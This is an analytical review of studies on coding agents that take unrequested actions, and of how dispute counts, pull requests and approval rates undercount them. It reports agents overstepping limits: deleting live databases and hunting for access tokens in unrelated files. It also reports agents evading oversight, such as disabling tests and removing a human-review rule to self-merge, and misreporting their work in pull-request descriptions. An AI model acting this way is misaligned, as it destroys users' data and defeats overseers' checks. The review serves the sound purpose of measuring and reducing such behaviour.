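This overlap matters because an agent that misunderstands a request needs to ask more questions, while one that understands it but adds extra work needs to stop sooner. Excluding every episode with both labels would leave about 1,000 cases of overreach, or 6% of all disputes.

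Tang and colleagues, however, label some unrequested actions as constraint violations instead. In one case, a developer wanted to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded the change into a full migration workflow. They class this as a constraint violation because the developer had asked for a minimal change. In another case, a developer wanted help setting up passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration in ways that replaced, or threatened to replace, the whole store of user accounts. The researchers give this case only the constraint label too, although they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint.

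Many other constraint violations have nothing to do with scope. Developers complained about agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, ignored an existing to-do list, or refused to use an available model. Adding the 38.33% to the 10.20% would therefore greatly overstate the share of disputes about unrequested actions, while the 10.20% alone leaves some out. A better figure would require rereading the constraint violations and counting those in which the agent did extra work.

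### Overreach fell as a share of disputes

Between February 2025 and April 2026, overreach, faulty code and misdiagnosis fell as shares of disputes, while constraint violations and inaccurate reports rose. The decline in overreach holds in editors, but the downward trend in terminals isn't statistically significant.

Overreach made up a falling share of disputes, and the total number of disputes also fell, by about 0.8 per 100 user turns each month, so visible disputes about overreach became rarer per turn. Constraint violations made up a rising share of this falling total, so the shares don't show whether agents broke stated constraints more or less often.

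Part of the overall decline may come from a change in the sample. Terminal sessions have fewer disputes per turn and are concentrated in the later months, which would lower the average over time even if no agent had improved.

Tang and colleagues suggest that developers of AI models find it easier to reward working code than adherence to a user's constraints, because tests can check the code automatically. This would explain why complaints about faulty code became less common relative to complaints about violated constraints. It explains the decline in overreach less well, since tests don't penalize an agent for adding extra code that works.

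Users may also have changed how they respond to extra edits. With a better undo button in their editor, they would write fewer complaints, even if agents made just as many of these edits.

### How silent undo leads to undercounting

Tang and colleagues count a dispute only if the developer objects in the conversation. They exclude cases where a developer rejects the agent's work or edits the code without comment, because the chat doesn't show them.

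Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) have a visible resolution. In 5.52% of these, the developer took over, meaning that they said in the chat that they would revert, patch or finish the work themselves. The takeover rate was highest for overreach, at 13.33%. The researchers think this is probably because clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback to the agent.

The 13.33% must be a share of the overreach episodes with a visible resolution, because 13.33% of all overreach episodes would be about 220 takeovers, and the study contains only about 83 across all symptoms. If overreach disputes were visibly resolved as often as others, there would be about 150 such episodes, and 20 would have ended in a takeover. The rate for all other disputes would then be just under 5%. The difference is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the explanation about undo rests on roughly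 20 cases.

If the explanation is right, the main count is too low. A developer who can remove an unwanted edit with one click has little reason to write a message about it, so the 20 or so takeovers counted would be the few that someone mentioned. Many more developers would have removed the edit without comment.

The researchers also say that users naturally object in words when an agent overreaches or violates a constraint, so the data captures these cases more completely than small coding errors that developers fix themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people deal with overreach by clicking undo.

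The two claims can both be true if developers fix small bugs silently even more often than they undo extra edits. But there is good reason to expect the opposite. Undoing an unrequested edit solves the problem, while undoing a faulty function leaves developers without the function they wanted. They may well have to ask the agent again, and that request would appear in the chat. On the other hand, a developer annoyed by an extra edit may write a message to stop the agent from doing it again. The study has no data on the people who stayed silent, so it can't show which they did more often.

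The study's check for missed episodes does not cover silent undos either. Two people read 30 sessions and gave the extraction an average score of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness, but they were looking for disputes that met the study's definition, which excludes silent undos.

The discarded records give a rough idea of how many unrequested actions the study leaves out. The researchers had told GPT-5.4 not to record work an agent started on its own initiative, such as refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). GPT-5.4 recorded many such cases anyway, and the second pass removed them if the quotations contained no objection. Unrequested actions without pushback made up 14.97% of the 13,778 discarded records, or about 2,060, which is more than the 1,640 overreach episodes the study kept.

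These 2,060 records aren't a reliable count of silent overreach. GPT-5.4 tended to criticize agents by its own standards, and some developers may have welcomed the extra work. The checking step also looked only at the quotations in each record, so it may have missed complaints elsewhere in the session. Still, a model told to ignore unrequested actions that drew no complaint found more of those than actions that did draw one. A search designed to find them would probably turn up many more.

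The study leaves out silent objections to overreach, so its 1,640 episodes are close to a minimum for disputed overreach in these sessions, apart from some mislabelled cases. The 10.20% share isn't a minimum, because the study also leaves out silent objections to bugs and misread requests. If developers silently fix bugs more often than they silently undo extra edits, the true share of overreach among all objections could be lower than 10.20%.

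### Pushback in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues use a model to give each user message one of four labels, based on the conversation up to that point. Because each message is classified separately, one long argument can count several times. None of the labels is specific to unrequested actions. The invented messages below return to the login example, in which the agent also replaced the password library.

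| Label | What it covers | A message that would probably get this label |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The user supplies missing information, corrects a mistake, or changes the requirements, direction or scope | "I said to change the images, not the password library" |
| Rejection | The user refuses or reverts the work without giving a specific correction | "Undo that" |
| Failure report | The user says the result doesn't work | "Now I can't log in" |
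| Not pushback | The user moves on, builds on the work or asks a question | "Why did you choose this password library?" |

All four messages respond to the same unrequested action, so no single label can serve as a count of overreach. The correction label is especially broad because it includes users who have changed their minds. One example in the instructions is "on second thought, skip the tests," which a user could say to an agent that had done nothing wrong and had written the tests on request.

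In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts, not counting interruptions. The rate barely differed between vibe coding and collaborative sessions. It varied more by topic, reaching 74% for work on the visible parts of websites and apps. People often refine a design by looking at it and asking for adjustments, so the high rate there may largely reflect how design work is done.

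The labels are also less accurate than those in Tang and colleagues' study. Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, because giving a larger one the full conversation before every message would have cost too much. On 100 human-labelled messages, it correctly separated pushback from other messages 79% of the time and chose the right one of the four labels 67% of the time. If the same share of labels were wrong across the dataset and every error went in the same direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The errors probably partly cancel out, but comparisons between the individual labels may be unreliable.

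The two studies report very different rates of objection, though they draw partly on the same sessions. About 70% of Tang and colleagues' terminal sessions come from SWE-chat, whose first release had a pushback rate of 41%, but Tang and colleagues found only about five disputes per 100 user turns in terminals. They combined related messages into one episode, required quotations as evidence, and told the model to record only problems that had materially held up the developer's work. Many of the messages that Baumann and colleagues count as pushback are presumably small adjustments that don't meet this standard.

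By the stricter count, users in terminals object to agents exceeding their instructions about once in 250 user turns. The 46% pushback rate therefore greatly overstates how common overreach is, even after a generous allowance for cases where users didn't object.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had a model identify the actions that users corrected, objected to or reverted in 89 recorded sessions. They then replayed each session with a simulated user and two versions of an agent, one told to repeat those actions and one told to avoid them. The version told to avoid them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, judged by how much of the user's work it completed and how many messages the user had to send.

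Replaying a session with a simulated user, but without the agent's extra edit, could help distinguish overreach from a user's change of mind. If the objection disappears, the edit probably caused it. If the simulated user still asks for the same change, the original message was more likely a new request. But the simulated users sometimes asked for work that the real users had never requested, so a replay can't prove what a particular person would have done.

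### Counting without a complaint

Researchers can also look for unrequested actions directly, whether or not the user objects. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside VS Code. They first categorized the problems in hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "Dislike" button, then had a language model look for the same problems in about 42,800 ordinary sessions from five weeks of use.

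The model flagged unrequested changes, including edits to unrelated files, in 6.62% of sessions. Failure to follow instructions, a broader category, appeared in 15.95%, and 29.2% of sessions had at least one problem of any kind, such as repetitive loops or failed tool calls.

The 6.62% figure probably leaves out some overreach. Nanda and colleagues put "excessive editing" under failure to follow instructions, so an agent that rewrites a whole file to fix one line could be counted there or as making an unrequested change. They also chose models that would raise few false alarms, aiming for at least 80% of flags to be correct, and a cautious model tends to miss more cases. If exactly 80% were correct, about 5.3% of sessions would contain a correctly flagged unrequested change, and any sessions the model missed would add to that.

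Unrequested changes occurred in 5.2% of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.55% of sessions with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers may have given the two models different tasks, so the difference may not be due to the models.

Meta also built a system called Wink that detects these problems during a session and sends the agent a correction, which the developer can't see. The corrections include reminders not to do more than the task requires. In a 15-day trial, developers with Wink intervened 4.2% less often per session than those without it. If other companies adopt similar systems, user objections could fall even if agents start to overreach as often as before, because software would catch the overreach before anyone notices it.

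In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organization Transluce likewise judged agents' actions whether or not users had complained. It examined about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and its own staff. One of its two measures, monitor evasion, covers agents that weaken or bypass a check on their work without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests or skipping a required review. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of sessions contained some monitor evasion, and 1.9% contained a severe case. The study did not measure overreach in general.

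Only some user objections concern unrequested actions. An agent that skips a required review, for example, has done less than the user asked. But in one case, an agent removed the rule requiring human review before a merge, merged its own work, and then restored the rule. The user had given no instructions about merging, so the merge and both rule changes were unrequested.

Transluce reports that agents in the severe cases were often overeager. These agents described disabling a check as pragmatic, particularly when they considered their changes minor. Almost half of the severe cases involved one user, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules, so the finding comes from a narrow set of sessions. The rate of monitor evasion also depends on how many users set up checks, since it can't occur in sessions without them.

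Under Transluce's rules, an action can be unauthorized even if the user never complains about it. A user authorizes the agent to bypass a check only by naming the bypass or by clearly knowing about it when approving, so "just get it done" isn't enough.

The user's reaction can still be hard to interpret. One agent repeatedly bypassed the project's protections to merge its own work, and the user responded by asking it to commit more changes. The user may have been glad to skip the usual process. Other users complained and later withdrew the complaint. An analyst who counted only objections would include the withdrawn complaints and miss the merges.

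### Which categories match

| Study | Closest category to an unrequested action | Requires an objection? | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Self-initiated overreach: 10.20% of disputes | Yes | Some unrequested actions count only as constraint violations |
| Baumann and colleagues | None; pushback follows 45.7% of prompts | Yes | Includes bug reports and changes of mind |
| Nanda and colleagues | Unrequested changes: 6.62% of sessions | No | Excessive editing can count as failure to follow instructions |
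| Transluce | Monitor evasion: 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions | No | Includes skipped checks and leaves out most other extra work |
| Lim and Neo | Edits after questions only: 6 to 31 of 100 cases | No | Covers one form of overreach, with a simulated user |

Overreach in Tang and colleagues' study most closely matches Meta's category for unrequested changes. Both cover work outside the user's request, although Meta's category is about changes to files and may not include a command that sends a message or deletes a branch. Constraint violations overlap with Meta's category for failing to follow instructions, which also includes misread intent. Baumann and colleagues' failure reports correspond roughly to complaints about faulty code, but their corrections have no counterpart in the other studies. Transluce's other measure, which covers agents that overstate their success rather than exceed their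 scope, fits well with Tang and colleagues' category for inaccurate reports.

Tang and colleagues found about eight overreach disputes per 100 sessions, and Meta's model flagged unrequested changes in 6.62 of every 100. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the studies cover different users, agents and tasks, and Meta's model may have missed many cases. The figures therefore don't show that users complain about nearly every unrequested change.

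Comparing categories within each study avoids some of these problems. Tang and colleagues found 3.8 constraint violations for every case of overreach, while Meta's model flagged 2.4 failures to follow instructions for every unrequested change. Unrequested changes were therefore relatively more common in Meta's study, which didn't depend on complaints, even though its instruction category was broader. This would be expected if users often undo or overlook extra edits without mentioning them. The evidence is weak, though, because Tang and colleagues count every dispute in a session, while Meta counts each kind of problem once. Repeated complaints about different broken constraints would therefore raise Tang and colleagues' ratio but not Meta's.

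## Unrequested actions that leave no trace in a pull request

In the example session, the user asked the agent to rename a function, and the pull request contains only the rename. A colleague reviewing it would have no reason to suspect that the agent had also raised a time limit, installed a testing library and started rewriting the tests.

### The example session in four records

| What the agent did | Decision log | Transcript | Commit | Pull request |
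|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed the function (requested) | Accepted | The request and the edits | The renamed lines | The renamed lines |
| Raised a time limit | Rejected | The edit, but not the click on Undo | Nothing | Nothing |
| Installed a testing library | Accepted by a saved rule | The command and its output | Nothing | Nothing |
| Started rewriting two test files | Possibly nothing | The edits and the interruption | Nothing | Nothing |

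An analyst needs both the transcript and the decision log to understand the time limit edit. Clicking Undo in an editor like VS Code doesn't change the conversation, so from the transcript alone, the user appears to have kept the edit. The decision log shows the rejection, but not that the user had asked only for a rename.

The user stopped the test rewrite before choosing Keep or Undo, so the log may contain no decision about those edits. The interruption and the restore are the only signs that the user objected.

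The installation is the easiest to miss because it looks like any other accepted call and the user never specifically objected to it. Only the transcript shows that the user had asked the agent to look for remaining uses of the old name, which doesn't require a new library. If the editor trims the conversation after a restore, as VS Code does, that evidence may disappear too. The only record of the accepted call might then be in exported telemetry, if someone had turned the export on.

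Whether an installation shows up in the pull request also depends on the programming language. In Python, `pip install` installs a library without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. The JavaScript equivalent, `npm install`, normally also adds the named package to a project file, which the user may commit. A reviewer could therefore spot an unrequested installation in a JavaScript project but miss the same action in a Python one.

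Commits can contain slightly more than the pull request's overall diff. If the user had committed the higher time limit and reversed it in a later commit, the overall diff would show only the rename. A reviewer would have to open the individual commits to see that the limit had been raised.

### What a pull request misses

A pull request's diff shows changes to files that Git tracks, but an agent can affect much more. *Overeager Coding Agents* counts an unauthorized action as overeager if it changes the environment or reads from a listed sensitive location. The environment includes files, running processes, network connections and Git's stored data.

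The old settings file in that paper's cleanup example held the only copy of a live system's database address and access key. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted the file along with everything else in the folder. The automated check still counted the task as a success because the agent had removed the junk files. Developers usually tell Git to ignore files that contain passwords or keys, so a deletion like this in a real project would probably not appear in any diff.

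Reading a sensitive file doesn't change the project, so comparing versions can't reveal it, but a transcript can if it includes the command or file path.

The following table lists the main classes of unrequested action that a pull request misses.

| Class | Session event that could reveal it | When no session event does |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the user declined before they ran | A rejected tool call or plan | Telemetry is off, and the user later rewinds in a tool that deletes the messages |
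| Edits undone before the commit | A rejected hunk, a restore, or agent-written lines missing from the commit | An existing script makes the edit without listing it, and the user reverses it with Git |
| Commands that change the machine or a remote service | An accepted tool call, if the record includes the command | The command starts a script whose contents and effects aren't in the log |
| Unrequested actions in sessions that commit nothing the agent wrote | The tool calls in the transcript | Nobody saves the transcript or exports telemetry |
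| Unrequested actions in work the user abandoned | Tool calls, or an interruption or restore with no later commit | The only transcript was on the user's machine, and the user deletes it |

Because of the first two classes, two developers can open identical pull requests after very different sessions. One agent may have done exactly what the developer asked, while the other proposed ten extra changes that the developer refused or removed. A study of pull requests would score both agents the same, even though the second developer did much more work to keep the agent within the request.

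Leftover files can also stay out of a pull request if the user doesn't commit them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested agents on coding, file management and system tasks. On system tasks, agents created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs. In up to 53%, they altered the working environment, for example by installing dependencies or running `git checkout`, which can switch branches or discard uncommitted edits. Checks that looked only at task completion missed this behavior.

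The coding tasks produced fewer extra files, in at most 10.33% of cases, but they produced unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59.33%. A reviewer could see those changes in a diff if the developer committed them. These are all the highest rates in the results, and they come from a benchmark built to detect such behavior, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

Agents in ordinary sessions have many opportunities to change things outside the project. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues counted 31,556 calls to network commands such as `ssh` and `curl`, an average of almost two per session, and 208,746 Git and GitHub commands. Many of these calls only read information, and users presumably wanted most of them, but a single `curl` command can delete a database.

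In 25% of SWE-chat sessions (about 4,500), humans wrote all the committed code, so their pull requests, if any, contain no agent-written lines from those sessions. The agents were often active anyway. The median cost of using the agent was $1.33 per 100 committed lines in these sessions, compared with $0.92 in sessions where the user and the agent both contributed code. Committing fewer lines raises the cost per line, so the difference doesn't mean that the agents did more work in total. A study that identifies agent use by finding agent-written code would miss these sessions, along with any unrequested commands the agents ran in them.

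SWE-chat leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely. The sessions it includes have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that this average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. Both shares are hypothetical, because the dataset can't show how many sessions users abandoned.

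Work that users abandon later is easier to study because the diff and discussion normally stay on GitHub when a developer closes a pull request without merging it.

### How much damage the actions did

Tang and colleagues also labelled the damage in each of their 16,118 disputes, only about a tenth of which concern overreach.

| Damage | Meaning | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| None | No harm, and the developer didn't act on misleading output | 0.08% |
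| Effort or trust only | The developer spent time on misleading output, without damage to the system | 90.50% |
| Easily reversed | The agent's change took effect, but a quick revert could undo it | 8.44% |
| Hard to reverse | The change was effectively permanent or required substantial rebuilding | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Unobservable | The log doesn't show the outcome | 0.91% |

In most visible disputes, the developer therefore loses time or trust rather than data. An agent's unrequested change to the proportions of a slide presentation counts as easily reversed damage, but the changes that replaced a store of user accounts count as hard to reverse because the developer reported that they had destroyed user data.

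The exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the human reference labels in only 64% of the 100 test cases, the lowest accuracy of any label in the study. Two people labelling the same cases independently agreed on 71%. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis, it often differed from GPT-5.4 on whether a case was wasted effort or easily reversed damage, but it also labelled few cases (below 2%) as damage that was hard to reverse.

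The study also recorded where the damage occurred in the 1,372 episodes that had any.

| Location of the damage | All | Editors | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code or task in progress | 75.80% | 83.67% | 58.85% |
| Other project files, repository content or Git history | 18.51% | 12.70% | 31.03% |
| The machine's tools and settings | 2.11% | 2.03% | 2.30% |
| External systems, including remote pushes and deployments | 3.57% | 1.60% | 7.82% |

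In terminals, the percentages correspond to about 135 cases of damage to the wider project and 34 to external systems. Tang and colleagues suggest that damage by terminal agents extends further because their work more often includes deployment, version control and calls to outside services.

A pull request is most likely to show damage to the code in progress, unless the developer has already repaired it. It may show some damage to the wider project, but a commit to the wrong branch could easily fall outside it. Changes to the machine or to an external service normally don't appear in the diff.

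The most serious damage was mostly in places a diff doesn't cover. Of the 11 episodes that were hard to reverse, five affected external systems, four the wider project, one the machine and one the code in progress. By comparison, only 3.23% of the easily reversed cases affected external systems. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorized to do. One agent finalized a release without confirmation, another rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded core packages on a machine used for training models. Eleven cases are too few for reliable percentages, but it makes sense that changes outside the project would be harder to reverse, since Git can't restore them.

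Overall damage was low partly because developers supervised the agents. In 91.49% of the disputes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. It corrected itself without an objection in only 2.99%. Tang and colleagues warn that this supervision will be harder to sustain as developers give agents longer tasks that run in the background.

The figures also leave out damage that nobody noticed during the session. If an agent changes a setting on a server and the developer discovers it a week later, the transcript may contain no dispute to label.

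### Two deletions of live databases

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

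1. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, which is a separate setup for testing.
2. It ran into a problem with mismatched credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.
4. It used `curl` to send the deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained live data and its backups.

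The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the central facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any request from a person or an automated script. He also wrote that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database". Railway's request records alone couldn't establish that, so he presumably relied on PocketOS's account.

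Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, so an analyst could label the incident permanent or reversible depending on when they assessed it. Railway also began delaying deletions made through this route by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions in its dashboard.

The deletion left evidence in the session, which included the command and the agent's later explanation, and in the records of Railway, which received the request. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor showed a permission prompt, so a decision log might have recorded the command as approved by the user or by a rule. A pull request wouldn't have shown the deletion, because the command changed no project files.

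The agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that Crane had never asked it to delete anything. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what caused its behavior. The evidence that the deletion was unrequested is much stronger, because it comes from the task Crane described and the command the agent ran. The agent's search for a token in an unrelated file may also count as unrequested, even though reading the file changed nothing.

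In July 2025, an agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database belonging to the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that it contained data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems, so the deletion was unrequested and also violated a constraint.

Fortune's account relies on Lemkin's social media posts about the conversation with the agent. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged running unauthorized commands. The public evidence came from the session and the missing data. This deletion might not have appeared in a pull request, for the same reason as the one at PocketOS.

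Both deletions became public because the users lost something important and wrote about it. An agent that deletes an unused test database may run a very similar command, but the user has much less reason to notice or report it.

### What reviewers see that session logs may not

A pull request can reveal objections from people who never saw the session. Suppose the user in the example had kept the higher time limit and committed it. The session records would show that the user accepted the change without complaint, but a reviewer might ask why a rename needed a configuration change.

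Reviewers may also know parts of the project that the user doesn't. Khelifi and colleagues studied how people intervened in agents' pull requests (*Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 2026). Most interventions offered guidance, such as explaining the project's context or enforcing its conventions. A user who doesn't know those conventions might accept an extra edit without seeing a problem.

Some unrequested changes are easier to find in the diff than in the agent's summary of its work. A sample inventory from Lim and Neo records whether each unrequested action was disclosed, committed and reversible, and whether it affected shared systems. In the sample, the user tells an agent not to touch anything outside a parser. The agent deletes failing tests elsewhere and never mentions it, though a reviewer could find the deletion in the diff. It also changes the time zone setting in the automated checks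 that the whole team appears to share.

Comparing a pull request's description with its diff can help too. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches in 1.7% of agents' pull requests. Some descriptions listed changes the agent hadn't made, and others understated the scope of the work. The paper advises reviewers to check whether a description seems too short for the amount of code changed. An understated scope could be a sign of unrequested work, or the agent may have described requested work badly.

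Developers often change agents' code after opening the pull request, and session logs that end at the first commit may not include these changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found such changes in 214 of 475 merged agent pull requests, or 45.1%. Of the revised pull requests, 47.7% included bug fixes and 29.0% documentation updates, so many of these changes were probably not responses to unrequested work. Human-written pull requests needed revision almost as often, at 41.5%.

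Pull requests are an incomplete record of human objections because many receive no comments from a person. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews on 71.08% of the agents' pull requests. AI agents were the only reviewers on 57.63% of those, so people left recorded reviews on only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. People may have checked more than that, since a maintainer can read a diff and merge it without commenting.

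When people did comment on the agents' pull requests, 25.92% of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.63% on human-written ones. Some of these instructions may be like the pushback users type during a session. If the agent responds in a new cloud session, a log of the developer's original session won't include the exchange.

Reviewers usually can't see what the developer asked for, which makes unrequested actions harder to judge. The reviewer who questions the time limit can't tell from the diff whether the agent added it or the developer requested it, and has to ask the developer or read the transcript if the project keeps one.

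## Why a low rejection rate does not show that an agent stayed in scope

Developers might reject only 1% of an agent's tool calls even if the agent often does things they didn't request. An unrequested action adds to the rejection rate only if the harness asks a person to approve it. The person then has to look at the action, notice that it goes beyond the request and object, and the tool has to log the objection. In the example session, the harness never asked about the testing library because a saved rule allowed the installation.

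### Two teams with the same agent

A simple formula shows how much these conditions matter:

**Rejections per call = *p*[*od* + (1 − *o*)*f*]**

- *p* is the share of calls that the harness puts to the user.
- *o* is the share of calls that are unrequested.
- *d* is the chance that the user rejects an unrequested call when asked.
- *f* is the chance that the user rejects a requested call when asked, for example because the code is wrong.

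The formula assumes that requested and unrequested calls are equally likely to reach the user.

In this invented example, two teams use the same agent, and 5% of its calls are unrequested on each team. The careful team reviews every call and rejects 60% of the unrequested ones. The hands-off team reviews 30% of calls and rejects 30% of the unrequested ones it reviews. Both teams reject 2% of the requested calls they review.

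| Per 1,000 calls | Careful team | Hands-off team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls put to the user | 1,000 | 300 |
| Unrequested calls | 50 | 50 |
| Unrequested calls rejected | 30 | 4.5 |
| Requested calls rejected | 19 | 5.7 |
| Rejection rate | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Unrequested calls that go ahead | 20 | 45.5 |

The agent behaves the same way with both teams, but the careful team's rejection rate is almost five times as high. The hands-off team lets more than twice as many unrequested calls go ahead. For the hands-off team's rejection rate to reach 4.9%, about half of the agent's calls would have to be unrequested.

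The value of *d* depends on every step between the prompt appearing and the call being rejected. If the careful team looks closely at every prompt, notices 75% of the unrequested calls and objects to 80% of those, it rejects 60% of them. An equally perceptive and strict team that looks closely at only half of its prompts rejects 30%. That team would probably also miss some of the faults in requested calls. If *f* were halved too, the hands-off team's rejection rate would be 0.7%.

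### Calls that never reach the user

A user who approves every action in advance has a rejection rate of zero, whatever the agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been auto-approved, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how common auto-approval is in ordinary use.

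Users can also reduce the number of prompts gradually. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products most often do this by letting users permanently allow an action, and each such permission lets the agent do more without asking. Unless users later remove those permissions, *p* can only fall. If the careful team saved enough rules to halve the number of calls it sees, its rejection rate would drop from 4.9% to about 2.5% with no change in the agent. Experienced users also turn on full auto-approval more often than less experienced ones.

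Some unrequested actions don't trigger a prompt even under cautious settings. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent run read-only commands without asking, so a user might see no prompt until the agent tried to use a token it had found.

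On the other hand, prompts tend to cover riskier calls, which may include a larger share of the unrequested calls than of the requested ones. Suppose the hands-off team sees 60% of unrequested calls but only 30% of requested ones. Its rejection rate rises to about 1.5%, still less than a third of the careful team's.

An analyst who knows the source of each decision can exclude the calls that no person saw. This removes *p* from the formula, but the rate for the remaining calls still depends on how carefully people review them.

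### How closely people look

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It links this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't demonstrate it, because attentive users would also accept most prompts from an agent that mostly proposed sensible things. A single average also can't show whether users' attention declined over time, as it would with fatigue.

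Nor does the figure show how often the agent exceeded its instructions. A 93% acceptance rate means that users refused 7% of the calls they saw, so *od* + (1 − *o*)*f* = 7%. Several explanations fit:

| Chance of rejecting an unrequested call (*d*) | Chance of rejecting a requested call (*f*) | Share of calls that were unrequested (*o*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7% | 0% |
| 60% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 2% | 18% |

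Surveys give more direct evidence of how carefully people read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed others about the patterns from those interviews. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported.

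How carefully users check also depends on what the agent asks to do. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when the request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when the request is unexpected. Users may therefore look closely at an unrequested deletion but not at an unrequested test file.

Employers can't assume that a team with strict code review also scrutinizes what its agents do. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

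Developers who knew about the risks didn't approve actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents.

The same survey suggests that *p* and *d* tend to be low together, as they are for the invented hands-off team. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when the agents did ask. This pattern held for 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type that Wu and colleagues tested. If it is general, rejection rates would be lowest on the teams that delegate most, where unrequested actions are most likely to go ahead.

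Studies that observe people at work are more reassuring. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers using Cursor followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and read diffs or explanations after 75% of its responses. But they knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more attentive. The study also dates from mid-2025, when agents typically worked for shorter stretches.

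Time spent looking is an imperfect measure of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The engineers spent longer looking at the labelled code but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Likewise, a user who takes a long time to answer a permission prompt may be puzzled by the command rather than checking it against the request.

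The best evidence of change over time comes from pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months in 2025.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the pull request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

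Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and the overall approval rate rose by less between the two, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with reviewers inspecting less after many uneventful reviews. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable. The drop in comments doesn't settle the question. Reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than about one they want revised, so the drop could result from the rise in approvals rather than being separate evidence of less care.

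If users of interactive agents change in a similar way, their rejection rates will fall with experience. Earned trust and habituation would produce the same decline in the logs.

### Noticing an unrequested action and objecting to it

A person can read a prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. In 31 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what that person expected.

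An extra edit is also easier to miss among 30 requested ones than on its own. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found it difficult to review large changes or changes to several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

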